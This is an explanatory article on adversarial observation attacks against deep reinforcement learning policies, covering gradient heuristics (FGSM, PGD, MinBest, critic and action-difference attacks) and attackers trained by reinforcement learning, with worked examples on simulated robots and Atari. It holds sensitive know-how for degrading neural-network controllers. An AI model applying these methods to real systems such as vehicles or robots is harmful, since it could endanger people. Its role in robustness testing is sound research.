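# Trained attackers versus gradient heuristics: observation attacks on deep reinforcement learning policies

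## What does it mean to attack a policy through its observations?

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that earned a high reward. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network picks the actions. Networks trained this way play video games, control simulated robots and drive experimental cars. As with image classifiers, a small, carefully chosen change to their input can ruin their output. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) showed this for networks that play Atari games, using a quick gradient computation to choose the change.

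An attacker can choose how to change a policy's observations by applying a fixed rule at every step, or by training another reinforcement learning agent solely to make the original one fail.

### States, actions, rewards and the return

One example is the simulated walking robot documented on the *Walker2D* page of Gymnasium, a widely used open-source library of test environments. The robot is a flat figure with a torso and two legs, and it has to walk to the right without falling over. Its state, s, consists of seventeen numbers: the height and tilt of the torso, the angles of six joints, and nine velocities. At each step, the robot's controller chooses an action, a, which sets the torque at each of the six joints. The simulator then advances by 0.008 seconds and returns a reward: one point for staying upright, plus the forward speed in metres per second, minus a small penalty for large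 torques. The episode ends when the torso sinks below 0.8 metres, when it tips more than one radian from the vertical, or after 1,000 steps.

The controller is called the policy, written π. For each state s, it gives a probability distribution over actions, π(·|s). The robot samples its action from this distribution, though in many tests it takes the average action instead. The return is the total reward over an episode. The walker would earn a return of about 1,000 by standing still for a whole episode, while a return of 4,500 requires walking upright at roughly 3.5 metres per second.

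During training, algorithms usually maximise a discounted version of this total, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 per cent as much as an immediate one. Published attack results are generally undiscounted totals per episode, averaged over ten episodes in the tests by Huang and colleagues and over 50 in most of the robot experiments. A policy's natural return is the total it collects when nobody interferes.

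### Changing the observation and nothing else

A policy never sees the state directly. It receives an observation from sensors or a screen, and *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning Security with Application to Autonomous Driving* (Demontis, Pintor and colleagues, 2021) notes that this observation may differ from the state simply because sensors are imprecise. An observation attack deliberately increases this difference. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) introduced the standard formal version and illustrated it with a car that plans its route from GPS coordinates. A wrong coordinate does not change the car's actual position, but it can make the car turn into a wall.

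At each step, the attacker reads the environment's true state s and picks a perturbed observation ŝ. The victim, meaning the fixed and already trained policy under attack, receives ŝ in place of s and chooses its action from π(·|ŝ). The next state and the reward depend on s and the action, so ŝ affects them only through the action. With the walker, the attacker might report a torso that leans slightly further forward than it really does. The victim corrects for a lean that isn't there, and its torques leave the real body in a slightly worse posture, which persists after the false reading is gone.

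Without a limit on ŝ, the problem would be trivial, because the attacker could feed the victim nonsense. The usual limit is a perturbation budget ε, which means that no coordinate of ŝ may differ from the same coordinate of s by more than ε (‖ŝ − s‖∞ ≤ ε). At every step, the attacker may shift all 17 of the walker's readings from their true values by the full ε.

The size of the change that ε allows depends on its units. For the robots, Zhang and colleagues apply ε to normalised readings. A normalised reading is normally the raw reading minus its average, divided by its standard deviation, so ε = 0.05 allows a shift of up to a twentieth of a standard deviation. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) sets ε in raw units, where the same value can be large for one sensor and negligible for another. Values of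 ε from papers with different conventions therefore cannot be compared directly.

The survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists the environment, rewards, actions and the policy itself as possible targets, in addition to observations. An attack on actions leaves the walker's readings alone and alters the torques after the policy has chosen them. An attack on training data corrupts the rewards or examples from which the policy learns. An opponent in the same game, such as another robot that trips the walker, changes the true state by its own moves, and the walker observes that state correctly.

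### The worst-case return

Take a victim π and a budget ε. Anything an attacker might do can be written as a function ν that assigns to each state s a permitted observation ν(s), and each such function leads to some expected return. The worst-case return is the lowest of them:

An observation attack changes what a policy π sees. At each step t, the attacker replaces the state sₜ with ν(sₜ), and the policy draws its action aₜ from π(·|ν(sₜ)). The attacker can change each coordinate of the state by at most ε, so ‖ν(sₜ) − sₜ‖∞ ≤ ε at every step. The attacker chooses ν to minimize the policy's expected total reward, and the lowest value it can reach is J_ε(π) = min over ν of E[r₀ + r₁ + r₂ + …].

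The theory discounts the rewards, but the idea is the same. Zhang and colleagues (2020) showed that an optimal attacker exists for any fixed victim and that it can be deterministic, so the attacker gains nothing by randomising. A follow-up, *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021), describes the return under this attacker as an absolute lower bound on the victim's expected return.

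A toy example from the 2020 paper shows how much natural and worst-case returns can differ. It has three states and two actions. Action 2 earns a point in state S1, action 1 earns a point in S2 and S3, and every other choice earns nothing. The best policy always picks the rewarded action. If the attacker shows it S2 when the true state is S1, and S1 when the true state is S2 or S3, the same policy always picks the wrong action and its return drops to zero. A policy that chooses by coin toss ignores its observations, so the attacker cannot affect it and it keeps its mediocre rewards. The example involves no neural network. The best policy fails because it relies on its observations, which it needs to pick the rewarded action.

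With three states, the minimum can be worked out by hand. Nobody can do this for the walker, which involves 17 continuous readings and a neural network, so experimenters have to try attacks and record the victim's return. Every attack that respects the budget gives an expected return at or above the minimum, so an attack that drives the walker down to 1,000 points shows that the worst case is no better than about 1,000. If an attack does little damage, an untried one could still do more.

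In the 2021 experiments, random noise within ε = 0.05 lowered an undefended walker's average return from 4,472 to 3,007. This shows only that the worst-case return is at most about 3,007, with a standard error of some 170 points from averaging over only 50 episodes. It doesn't show that the walker is sturdy, because other perturbations within the same limit could lower the return further. A lower bound on the worst case would require a certificate, a proof that covers every permitted perturbation, and Zhang and colleagues judged certifying returns infeasible for most tasks.

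### Where the experiments take place

Most of the evidence comes from two families of simulated tasks. One uses robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The table gives the budgets and natural returns from the 2021 paper by Zhang and colleagues. The victims in the table had no defence.

| Robot | Body | Observed numbers | Torques | ε | Natural return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | one leg | 11 | 3 | 0.075 | 3,167 |
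| Walker2d | two legs | 17 | 6 | 0.05 | 4,472 |
| HalfCheetah | flat two-legged runner | 17 | 6 | 0.15 | 7,117 |
| Ant | four legs | 111 | 8 | 0.15 | 5,687 |

Later work has largely kept these settings. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) reuses all four budgets, and *RobustRLlib* (2026), a benchmark library, still lists the same values for Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah. Each robot has its own reward formula, so returns on different robots can't be compared directly. On HalfCheetah and Ant, the return can fall below zero because moving backwards earns negative reward.

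An Ant observation has 111 numbers but may carry much less information than that length suggests, even though the attacker can perturb all of them. Only 27 are positions and velocities. The other 84 are contact forces, six for each of 14 links, according to the documentation of Gym, Gymnasium's predecessor. According to Gymnasium's *Ant* page, some older software combinations returned zero for every contact force, and the current version has 105 numbers because the maintainers removed six forces that were always zero.

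The other family is Atari video games, which the policy receives as pixels. In Huang and colleagues' set-up, the input is the last four frames, converted to grey and shrunk to 84 × 84 pixels. This gives 28,224 numbers, each scaled to between 0 and 1. The action is one of at most 18 joystick moves. Score ranges differ from game to game. In Pong, scores run from −21, a total loss, to 21.

On this scale, one grey level of an 8-bit image is 1/255, or about 0.004, which is the Atari budget in the 2020 paper. In Sun and colleagues' main Atari comparison, the budget ε is smaller than one grey level for 12 of the 13 pairings of game and victim type, and it is as low as 0.0002 for Pong. Rounding the frames back to 8 bits would erase most perturbations of that size, so the attacker in these experiments needs access to the numbers entering the network, and altering the screen would not be enough.

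Three training algorithms produced most of the victims in these comparisons:

- PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which trained the robots in the table, collects a batch of experience, makes the actions that did better than expected more likely, and clips the update so that the policy does not change too much at once.
- DQN (deep Q-network), used on Atari, estimates for each available action the discounted reward that would follow it, and takes the action with the highest estimate.
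- A2C (advantage actor-critic), also used on Atari, trains a policy alongside an estimate of how much reward the current state promises, and uses that estimate to judge whether an action did better or worse than expected.

### What the attacker has access to

A white-box attacker has the victim's network weights and can use them to compute gradients, which show how each input number affects the output. It may still lack information about the environment. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, for example, it has the policy but not the rules by which the environment moves from state to state.

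A black-box attacker cannot see the victim's weights or gradients, but what it can access varies widely. In the black-box tests by Huang and colleagues, the attacker trains a separate policy on the same game, computes perturbations against that policy, and relies on them to work on the victim too. The trained attacker in the 2021 paper by Zhang and colleagues needs no gradients either, but it has to run the real victim repeatedly and collect its rewards. The attacker in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks* has much less access. It learns only from recordings of the task done safely and never queries the victim beyond its normal operation.

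The worst-case return depends on the victim, the environment and ε, not on the attacker's access to the victim. Access only affects how easily an attacker can get close to that return. A developer testing their own policy has the weights, so they have little reason to limit the test to what an outsider could do.

Fixed-rule attacks are the natural tests to start with because they need no training. However, Sun and colleagues warn that a policy can do well against naive attacks and still fail totally against a learned attacker with the same budget. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, argue that testing against only a few attacker configurations can also overestimate robustness. They ran 2,328 learned attackers against each policy, where earlier work typically ran 30 to 200. With both fixed-rule and learned attacks, the published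 figure is the lowest return found, which depends on how thorough the search was, and the policy's true worst case may be lower.

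## How do heuristic attacks choose each perturbation?

At each step, a heuristic attack applies a fixed rule made up of an objective and a search method. The objective scores each candidate observation ŝ by its effect on the victim, and the search method looks for the best score among the observations that the budget ε allows. Researchers took the search methods almost unchanged from work on image classifiers, but they had to rethink the objectives because a moment in a game, unlike an image, has no correct label.

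### Searching with gradients

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced for image classifiers, needs only one gradient per perturbation. The idea is easiest to see with a linear function, g(x) = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ. If each input can change by at most ε, g increases most when every input with a positive weight rises by ε and every input with a negative weight falls by ε. The total increase is ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|).

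A neural network isn't linear, but Huang and colleagues note that deep networks often behave linearly over surprisingly large regions. Within such a region, the gradient plays the part of the weights. To raise a loss L, the attacker sets

ŝ = s + ε · sign(∇L(s)),

where sign turns each coordinate of the gradient into +1 or −1. To lower a loss, the attacker subtracts instead of adding.

FGSM works well on large inputs because all the small changes push the output in the same direction. Suppose an Atari network were linear in its 28,224 inputs, with weights of equal size m. FGSM would change the output by 28,224εm. Random changes of +ε or −ε would mostly cancel out, typically changing the output by about √28,224 × εm = 168εm, so using the gradient would make the attack about 168 times as strong. For the walker's 17 readings, the factor would be only about 4.

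Projected gradient descent (PGD) drops the assumption that one gradient describes the whole permitted range. It takes K small steps and computes a new gradient at each one:

ŝₖ₊₁ = clip(ŝₖ + η · sign(∇L(ŝₖ))), starting from ŝ₀ = s.

The projection clips any coordinate that has moved more than ε from its true value back to that limit. For DQN victims, Zhang and colleagues (2020) give η = ε/K as the usual step size, so K steps can never leave the permitted range. Against defended policies, Sun and colleagues used 30 steps of ε/10. These could add up to 3ε, so clipping is essential. Thirty steps also require computing thirty gradients, and the search may still stop at a local optimum.

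### A victim with three actions

A made-up example from a game like Pong shows how the objectives differ. The ball is heading for the upper part of the screen, and the victim can move its paddle up, stay still or move down. Each action has a Q-value, Q(s, a), the expected discounted reward from taking action a in state s and then following the victim's policy. Moving up is worth 0.8, staying still 0.6 and moving down −0.5. For simplicity, the budget allows only three perturbed observations, A, B and C.

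| What the victim sees | Up | Stay | Down | Expected value | KL divergence from the first row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True state | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.61 | 0 |
| A | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.21 |
| B | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.69 | 0.59 |

The expected value weights the Q-value of each action by its probability. The action-difference attack below uses KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ.

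### MinBest: making the preferred action less likely

An attack on an image classifier raises the loss on the correct label. A policy comes with no correct answers, so Huang and colleagues assumed that the victim was already good at its task and treated its preferred action as the correct one. If a⁺ is the action with the highest probability in the true state, the attacker wants to

minimise π(a⁺|ŝ), which is the same as maximising −log π(a⁺|ŝ).

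The second form is the usual cross-entropy loss from image classification, so FGSM applies directly. Sun and colleagues call this attack MinBest.

A DQN victim chooses the action with the highest Q-value. A tiny change to the input usually doesn't change which action it chooses, so the gradient of that choice is zero almost everywhere. Huang and colleagues therefore converted the Q-values into probabilities with a softmax, exp Q(s, a) / Σ exp Q(s, b), where the sum runs over all actions b. They used these probabilities only to compute the perturbation, and the victim still acted on its highest Q-value.

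MinBest requires the victim's weights but not rewards or knowledge of the environment. In the example it picks A, which halves the probability of moving up. All the lost probability goes to staying, which is nearly as good, so the expected value only falls from 0.61 to 0.55. The objective doesn't measure how bad the replacement action is. MinBest also needs a short list of actions with a probability for each, so Sun and colleagues left it out of their tests on robots.

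Huang and colleagues also tried other limits on the perturbation. One limit caps the total change across all pixels and lets the attacker concentrate that change on a few pixels. In Pong, this produced a fake ball below the real one.

Korkmaz (2020), in *Nesterov Momentum Adversarial Perturbations in the Deep Reinforcement Learning Domain*, used the same objective with a different search. Momentum methods carry part of the earlier gradients into each new step. In the ordinary form, the attacker keeps a running direction

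gₖ₊₁ = μgₖ + ∇L(ŝₖ) / ‖∇L(ŝₖ)‖₁

and steps along the sign of gₖ₊₁. The decay factor μ sets how much of the old direction survives, which steadies the search when successive gradients disagree. Nesterov's version computes the gradient slightly ahead, at the point where the accumulated momentum is already leading.

Sun and colleagues ran the momentum version of MinBest for ten iterations with μ = 0.5, and found that varying μ from 0.01 to 0.9 made little difference. Their plain MinBest attack took a single FGSM step. Any advantage of the momentum version in their results may therefore come from the nine extra iterations rather than from momentum.

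### The critic attack: aiming for the worst action

Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks*, pointed out that making the best action less likely doesn't necessarily make the worst one more likely. They defined the worst action, a⁻, as the one with the lowest Q-value in the true state. For discrete actions, their attacker tries to

maximise π(a⁻|ŝ).

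The Q-values come from the victim's critic, the network that estimates how good each action is. For a DQN victim, this is the same network that picks the actions.

Their procedure computes one gradient and then tries several random step lengths along it. For each trial observation, it finds the action the victim would take and checks the value of that action in the true state. It then uses the perturbation that led to the lowest value. This check accounts for a good part of the attack's strength. In tests on cart-pole (balancing a pole on a cart) and mountain car (driving an underpowered car uphill), random noise with the same check did more damage than the attack by Huang and colleagues. Observations in these tasks contain only four and two numbers, respectively, so a few random trials cover the permitted range fairly well. I would not expect the same result for observations with 28,224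 pixels.

With continuous actions there is no list from which to pick the worst one. Pattanaik and colleagues handled this case for DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), an algorithm that trains a policy with a single definite action for each state, π(s), together with a critic Q(s, a). The attacker's aim is to

minimise Q(s, π(ŝ)).

The victim responds to ŝ, but its action takes effect in s, so s has to stay fixed inside Q. The original gradient let both vary:

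∇Q(s, π(s)) = ∂Q/∂s + (∂Q/∂π)(∂π/∂s).

The first term measures how the value would change if the robot were actually in a different state, but an observation attack can't change the robot's state. Zhang and colleagues removed this term in 2020 and found the corrected attack more successful. The corrected attack repeats the step ŝₖ₊₁ = clip(ŝₖ − η · sign(∇Q(s, π(ŝₖ)))), taking the gradient only with respect to ŝₖ.

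Sun and colleagues call this attack MinQ. For a victim that samples its actions, the attack chooses the perturbed observation ŝ that minimises Σ π(a|ŝ)Q(s, a), summed over all actions a. This sum is the expected value in the table. The attack picks B, which makes down the victim's most likely move and lowers the expected value to 0.21. The attacker needs a critic as well as the victim's weights.

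Unlike MinBest, the critic attack accounts for later rewards, because Q-values include them. However, these Q-values estimate the rewards of a victim that acts undisturbed from the next step on, while the real attack continues. Sun and colleagues proved that the rule sometimes misses the worst attack, and this is one way that can happen.

### Robust Sarsa: training a better critic

The effectiveness of the critic attack depends heavily on the critic's accuracy. Suppose the critic in the example wrongly rates staying at −0.6 instead of 0.6. The attack then computes −0.17 for A and −0.03 for B, so it picks A and pushes the victim towards staying, which reduces the victim's return very little.

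Zhang and colleagues had several reasons to distrust ordinary critics. A critic may be poorly trained, and even a fairly accurate one can have misleading slopes. Its estimate may drop sharply after a tiny change in the action that would barely affect the real robot. Because the attack follows these slopes, it can use its whole perturbation budget to cause a drop that exists only in the critic's estimate. The critic also plays no part once training ends, so a policy's robustness score shouldn't depend on which critic was used to train it.

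PPO raises a further difficulty because its critic estimates only V(s), the value of being in a state, and doesn't take an action as input. An attacker could search for the observation ŝ with the lowest V(ŝ). That state would be bad to be in, but the robot is still in the true state s, where its response to ŝ may work well. Zhang and colleagues found that this attack typically did not work well against PPO robots.

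Their solution was to train a new critic specifically for the attack. Robust Sarsa begins by running the fixed victim undisturbed and recording, for each step, the state, action, reward, next state and next action (s, a, r, s′, a′). The initials of this sequence gave the older Sarsa algorithm its name. The new critic then minimises

Σ [r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]² + λ Σ max [Q(s, â) − Q(s, a)]²,

where the maximum runs over all actions â close to a.

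The first sum pushes the value of each action towards the reward it brings plus the discounted value of the victim's next action. The second sum, weighted by λ, penalises the largest change in value that a slightly different action could produce. "Slightly different" might mean within 0.05 when actions run from 0 to 1, and this range grows from zero during training. Finding the exact maximum inside a neural network is hard, so the method uses a convex relaxation to compute a guaranteed upper bound and minimises that instead. The corrected critic attack then uses the trained critic in place of the victim's own.

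The penalty usually strengthens the attack. Zhang and colleagues attacked 25 policies for simulated robots with and without it, and the average return was lower with the penalty for 19 of them. The attack reduced the return of an undefended Hopper trained with PPO to 779 points with the penalty and 2,757 without it. The undefended Humanoid, a two-legged robot whose observations contain 376 numbers, was an exception. Its return fell to 716 without the penalty but only to 1,036 with it.

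In the Pong example, a Robust Sarsa critic that learns the right values picks B, as an accurate ordinary critic would. The example is only an analogy, because Robust Sarsa's penalty needs continuous actions, such as torques, that can differ slightly from one another.

Robust Sarsa needs the victim's weights, recordings of its behaviour and rewards, and some tuning. Zhang and colleagues tried several values of λ and used the most damaging critic, while Sun and colleagues reported the best of 30. The method is close to a trained attacker because it learns from experience. But that experience only covers the undisturbed victim, so the critic never learns where a series of perturbations leads.

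### The action-difference attack: changing the action as much as possible

The other attack that Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2020 needs no critic. The maximal action difference attack (MAD, or MaxDiff in the paper by Sun and colleagues) searches for the observation that changes the victim's action distribution the most. The attacker tries to

maximise D_KL(π(·|s) ‖ π(·|ŝ)), where D_KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p log(p/q).

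A PPO robot draws its torques from a normal distribution with mean μ(s) and, in these experiments, a covariance matrix Σ that is the same in every state. Maximising the divergence then means maximising

(μ(s) − μ(ŝ))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ(s) − μ(ŝ)).

This is the squared distance between the two average actions, with more weight on torques that the victim normally varies little.

A plain gradient search can't move from its starting point, the true state s. The divergence is at its minimum of zero when ŝ = s, so the gradient there is also zero. The attack adds random noise to the gradient at every step, which is enough to move ŝ away from s.

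A theorem in the same paper motivates targeting the difference. It bounds the value a victim can lose under the worst attack by α times the largest total variation distance between π(·|s) and π(·|ŝ), where α is 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] times the largest absolute reward. Total variation distance runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1. So a victim whose actions barely change can lose only a little value. A large change in actions doesn't necessarily mean a large loss, because a very different action may be just as good.

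The bound is also very loose. With γ = 0.99, α is about 19,800 times the largest reward, but the discounted return can't fall by more than 200 times that reward, so the theorem is informative only when the total variation distance stays below about 1 per cent. The theorem is a reason to try the attack, but it doesn't guarantee that the attack will do much harm.

In the example, MAD picks C because C lowers the probability of staying from 0.30 to 0.02, and KL divergence is large when a fairly likely action becomes very unlikely. But C also makes the victim more certain of its best move, and the expected value rises from 0.61 to 0.69. Zhang and colleagues use KL divergence because total variation distance is hard to compute for most distributions. Total variation would have picked B, with a distance of 0.32 against 0.30 for both A and C.

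MAD requires only the victim's weights, which makes it the simplest attack to run on a robot. Zhang and colleagues also combined it with Robust Sarsa. The hybrid minimises a weighted sum of the critic's value and the negative divergence, and they reported the lowest return across several weightings.

These rules, from 2017 to 2020, became the standard baselines for newer attacks. In 2021, Sun and colleagues compared their own attacker with MinBest, its momentum version, MinQ and MaxDiff on Atari, and with MaxDiff and Robust Sarsa on robots. *Beyond Worst-case Attacks* (2024) still used Robust Sarsa, but to represent conditions milder than the worst case, along with random noise. It also used two attackers trained by reinforcement learning, SA-RL and PA-AD, and described PA-AD as the strongest attack available. Andam and colleagues likewise focused on learned attackers in their 2026 tests.

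### Snooping: attacking through a copy

All of these searches need gradients from the victim's network or, as in the black-box tests by Huang and colleagues, from a substitute trained on the same game. *Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Inkawhich, Chen and Li, 2019) considers an attacker who has access to neither the victim's network nor the game. This attacker can alter frames on their way to the victim and eavesdrop on some of the signals between the victim and its environment. The paper gives the example of a vehicle that sends camera images over a wireless network to a server running the policy and receives commands through a separate channel.

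An attacker who can overhear the actions trains an imitator, a network that predicts the victim's action from the current frame. The recorded actions serve as labels, as in ordinary image classification. The attacker then computes

ŝ = s + ε · sign(∇[−log I(a⁺|s)]),

where I is the imitator and a⁺ is the action it considers most likely. This is MinBest applied to a copy, and the attacker hopes that the perturbation will also fool the original.

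Attackers who can't see the agent's actions have to train other networks. If they can see the rewards, they can train an "assessor", which predicts the discounted future reward. If they can see only the frames, they can train a "psychic", which predicts the next frame. Neither network outputs an action, so the attacker looks for a perturbation that increases the network's prediction error. As the target for that prediction, the attacker uses the network's own output plus a small constant, because without the constant the loss would be exactly zero.

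Inkawhich and colleagues report that such perturbations significantly reduced the performance of DQN and PPO victims on Atari games. They hypothesize that networks trained on related tasks rely on similar image features, so a change that misleads one tends to mislead the other. In Breakout, for instance, the paddle's movement between frames reveals what the victim did, and a network has to track that movement to predict the next frame. Behzadan and Hsu (2019), in *Adversarial Exploitation of Policy Imitation*, likewise used imitation learning to copy a victim's policy and attack the victim through the copy.

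In the Pong example, suppose the imitator gives moving up a probability of 0.35 under A, 0.45 under B and 0.85 under C. The attacker sends A, and the victim shifts towards staying, as it did under MinBest. But if the imitator wrongly gives moving up a probability of only 0.20 under C, the attacker sends C, which makes the victim more likely to choose its best move. The imitator is trained on the victim's reactions to ordinary frames, so training does little to correct its mistakes about perturbed ones.

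## How is an attacker trained by reinforcement learning?

Gradient heuristics choose each perturbation for its effect on the victim's next action. To account for later effects as well, an attacker has to learn how the victim and its environment respond to a long series of false observations. The attacker can learn this by trial and error, because when the victim's policy is fixed, attacking it is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem.

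### The attacker's decision problem

From the attacker's point of view, the victim is part of the environment. The attacker's action in state s is the observation ŝ it shows, and its reward is −r, where r is the victim's reward. Showing ŝ leads to the next state s′ with probability

p̂(s′|s, ŝ) = Σ π(a|ŝ) p(s′|s, a),

and brings an expected reward of

r̂(s, ŝ) = −Σ π(a|ŝ) r(s, a).

Both sums run over the victim's actions a. The environment determines p(s′|s, a), the probability of reaching s′ after action a, and r(s, a), the average reward for that action. Neither formula depends on anything that happened before the current step, so the attacker's problem is a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard kind of problem that reinforcement learning algorithms solve.

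In 2020, Zhang and colleagues proved that the best policy in this MDP is an optimal attack on the victim. Their version lets the attacker choose any state as the false observation, but it gives a large negative reward for any choice outside the budget, so the best policy never makes such a choice. An attacker who solved the MDP exactly would reduce the victim's return to its worst case.

The result requires a fixed victim that reacts only to its current observation. If the victim kept learning, the attacker's transition probabilities would shift during training. A victim with memory also reacts to earlier observations, so the current state no longer contains all the information the attacker needs. When Zhang and colleagues attacked victims that used recurrent networks, which carry information from one step to the next, they gave the attacker a recurrent network as well.

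Their 2021 paper illustrates the idea on a small grid. The victim earns a point for reaching a target cell and loses a point whenever it enters a trap. The attacker may tell the victim that it is in any of the four cells neighbouring its true position. Without an attack, the victim walks straight to the target. The trained attacker repeatedly sends it into a trap, so its undiscounted return falls without limit.

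Because the attacker maximises a sum of future rewards, it can accept a loss now for a gain later. The walker from the first section earns 4.5 points per step, so with γ = 0.99, an attacker that achieves nothing expects a discounted total of about −4.5/0.01 = −450. Suppose instead that its perturbations make the walker lurch forward, earning 6 points per step for 50 steps, and then fall, which ends the episode. The attacker's total is then only about −237. Each of the 50 steps looks like a failed attack because the walker earns more than usual, but the fall they lead to nearly halves the attacker's total loss.

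### SA-RL: learning the perturbation itself

The method that Sun and colleagues named SA-RL applies this idea directly. Zhang and colleagues represent the attacker by a neural network and train it as follows:

1. The attacker's network reads the true state s and outputs a probability distribution over perturbations. The attacker draws a perturbation Δ from it, with one number for each observed number, so 17 for the walker.
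2. The algorithm adds Δ to s and clips every coordinate to within ε of its true value. The result is ŝ.
3. The victim draws its action from π(·|ŝ), and the simulator returns the reward r and the next state s′.
4. The attacker stores (s, Δ, −r, s′).
5. After a batch of such steps, PPO updates the attacker's network. The next batch starts with the improved attacker.

The victim's weights stay fixed throughout. Clipping keeps the attacker within the budget, so it replaces the penalty used in the 2020 proof. The stored Δ is the network's proposal before clipping, which makes clipping part of the environment. With ε = 0.05, proposals of 0.08 and 0.30 for the same reading are both clipped to 0.05, so they have the same effect.

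The attacker's network is small. Like the victim's, it has two hidden layers of 64 units. A separate value network predicts how much reward the attacker can still expect from each state. PPO compares this prediction with what happened after each perturbation, and the difference is the advantage A. If the walker stumbles unexpectedly and its rewards fall, A is positive for the perturbations leading up to the stumble, and PPO makes them more likely. Writing ρ for the new probability of Δ divided by its probability when the batch was collected, PPO maximises the average of

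min[ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − c, 1 + c) A].

The constant c sets PPO's usual limit on each update and has nothing to do with the budget ε.

SA-RL needs no gradients from the victim because only ρ in the formula depends on the weights that PPO is adjusting, and ρ comes entirely from the attacker's own network. The victim affects the update only through A, which PPO calculates from recorded rewards. The attacker doesn't have to store the victim's actions, but it must feed false observations to the real victim, or to an exact copy in a simulator, for many episodes.

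Training does require the rewards, however, because without −r PPO cannot distinguish a damaging perturbation from a useless one. A developer has the reward formula, but an outsider may have to guess it. For a walking robot this may not be difficult, because anyone watching can measure its speed and see it fall.

An attacker can also pursue a different goal, defined by its own reward. *Optimal Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Russo and Proutiere, 2019) mentions leading the victim into chosen states, causing oscillations in a control system, and wasting energy. For wasting energy, the attacker's reward could be the square of the control signal. An attacker that only wants the system to reach certain states may need to observe only those states.

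*Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* does not use the victim's rewards. Its attacker learns a substitute policy and a model of the safety constraints from recordings, which need not show the victim. It then tests each candidate perturbation only on these models. Unlike SA-RL, which learns whether a perturbation works by trying it on the real victim, this attacker can't correct mistakes in its models that way.

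### Why "optimal" is in quotation marks

Zhang and colleagues put "optimal" in quotation marks when they name their attack. The proof concerns the best possible policy in the attacker's MDP, but PPO may find only a mediocre one, because it searches among the policies that one network can represent and uses a limited number of episodes. They therefore trained between 100 and 200 attackers with different settings for each victim and reported the lowest return.

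Sun and colleagues say that an attack has an "optimal formulation" if every exact solution of its stated objective is a strongest possible attack. SA-RL meets this definition, unlike the heuristics. But meeting it doesn't guarantee that training will find a solution, and exploration becomes the main difficulty in large problems.

Training the attacker can be difficult in small problems too. In mountain car, where the observation has only two numbers, an SA-RL attacker lowered the victim's return only to −128, when the lowest possible is −200. SA-RL has the right objective, but a weak result may simply mean that the attacker's training failed.

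### The 2019 formulation

Russo and Proutiere had described almost the same MDP before either paper by Zhang and colleagues. They restrict the attacker to observations within a distance ε of the true state, so they need no penalty. Their "white-box" attacker needs more knowledge than the term usually implies. It knows the victim's policy, the environment's transition probabilities and the rewards, and can compute the best attack without any trial runs. Their black-box attacker knows none of this in advance and learns only from the states and rewards it observes.

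They trained most of their attackers with DDPG, which trains a policy that picks one action for each state, along with a critic. They ruled out DQN because it needs a separate output for every possible action, and here every permitted observation is an action. They also ruled out methods that learn a probability distribution over actions, because they considered the set of perturbations too large. SA-RL later showed that one such method, PPO, can work on robots, since it can describe a distribution over perturbations with a few numbers per reading.

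The DDPG attacker outputs a vector x, and a fixed final layer scales it to the permitted length:

x → min(1, ε/‖x‖) · x.

Adding the result to s gives the false observation. In most of Russo and Proutiere's tests, ‖x‖ is the Euclidean length, so all readings share one budget. A limit of 0.05 on each of 17 readings would allow a Euclidean length of up to 0.05 × √17 ≈ 0.21, about four times a Euclidean limit of 0.05. Because a fixed layer applies the limit, they could train an attacker at ε = 0.05 and test it at other budgets by changing only that layer.

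To try new perturbations during training, the attacker adds random noise to x before the scaling. Its critic learns to predict how much future reward each false observation brings, and the network that produces x learns to produce observations with higher predicted reward. The gradients pass through the attacker's own two networks, so the basic version, like SA-RL, doesn't need the victim's weights.

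Russo and Proutiere also worked out how the attacker's critic relates to the victim's. If the attacker shows ŝ now and follows its attack policy afterwards, the value of that choice is

Q_attacker(s, ŝ) = −Σ π(a|ŝ) Q_attacked(s, a).

Q_attacked(s, a) is the victim's expected discounted reward if it takes action a now and the attack continues from the next step. The critic attack in the previous section minimises the same kind of sum, but uses Q-values for the case where the attack stops after the current step.

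The difference can change the choice of perturbation. In the Pong example, moving up was worth 0.8, staying 0.6 and moving down −0.5, and the critic attack picked observation B. Suppose that under continued attack the paddle has a reasonable chance of reaching the ball only if it moves up now. Moving up might then be worth 0.3, and the other two moves −0.6 each. The victim's expected value is −0.33 under A, −0.26 under B and 0.21 under C. The attacker now prefers A, which makes the victim least likely to move up.

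If the victim always responds to a given observation with the same action, two false observations that produce the same action work equally well for the attacker. The critic can therefore take the victim's action as input instead of the false observation. For a robot like the walker, the critic would receive six torques instead of 17 altered readings. Russo and Proutiere give a second algorithm that does this, but it has to send gradients through the victim's network, so the attacker needs access to the policy. The algorithm resembles a critic attack, except that its critic has learned from attacked episodes and a trained network produces the perturbations.

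Knowledge of the victim's policy can also guide the attacker's exploration. In tests on mountain car, the attacker mixed a gradient into its random noise at 35 per cent of steps, chosen at random. The gradient pointed towards the victim's least likely action and received more weight in states where the victim strongly preferred one action. Russo and Proutiere limited its use because applying it at every step would pull the attacker back towards a step-by-step heuristic. The gradient made the trained attacker somewhat stronger, though the benefit depended heavily on the settings.

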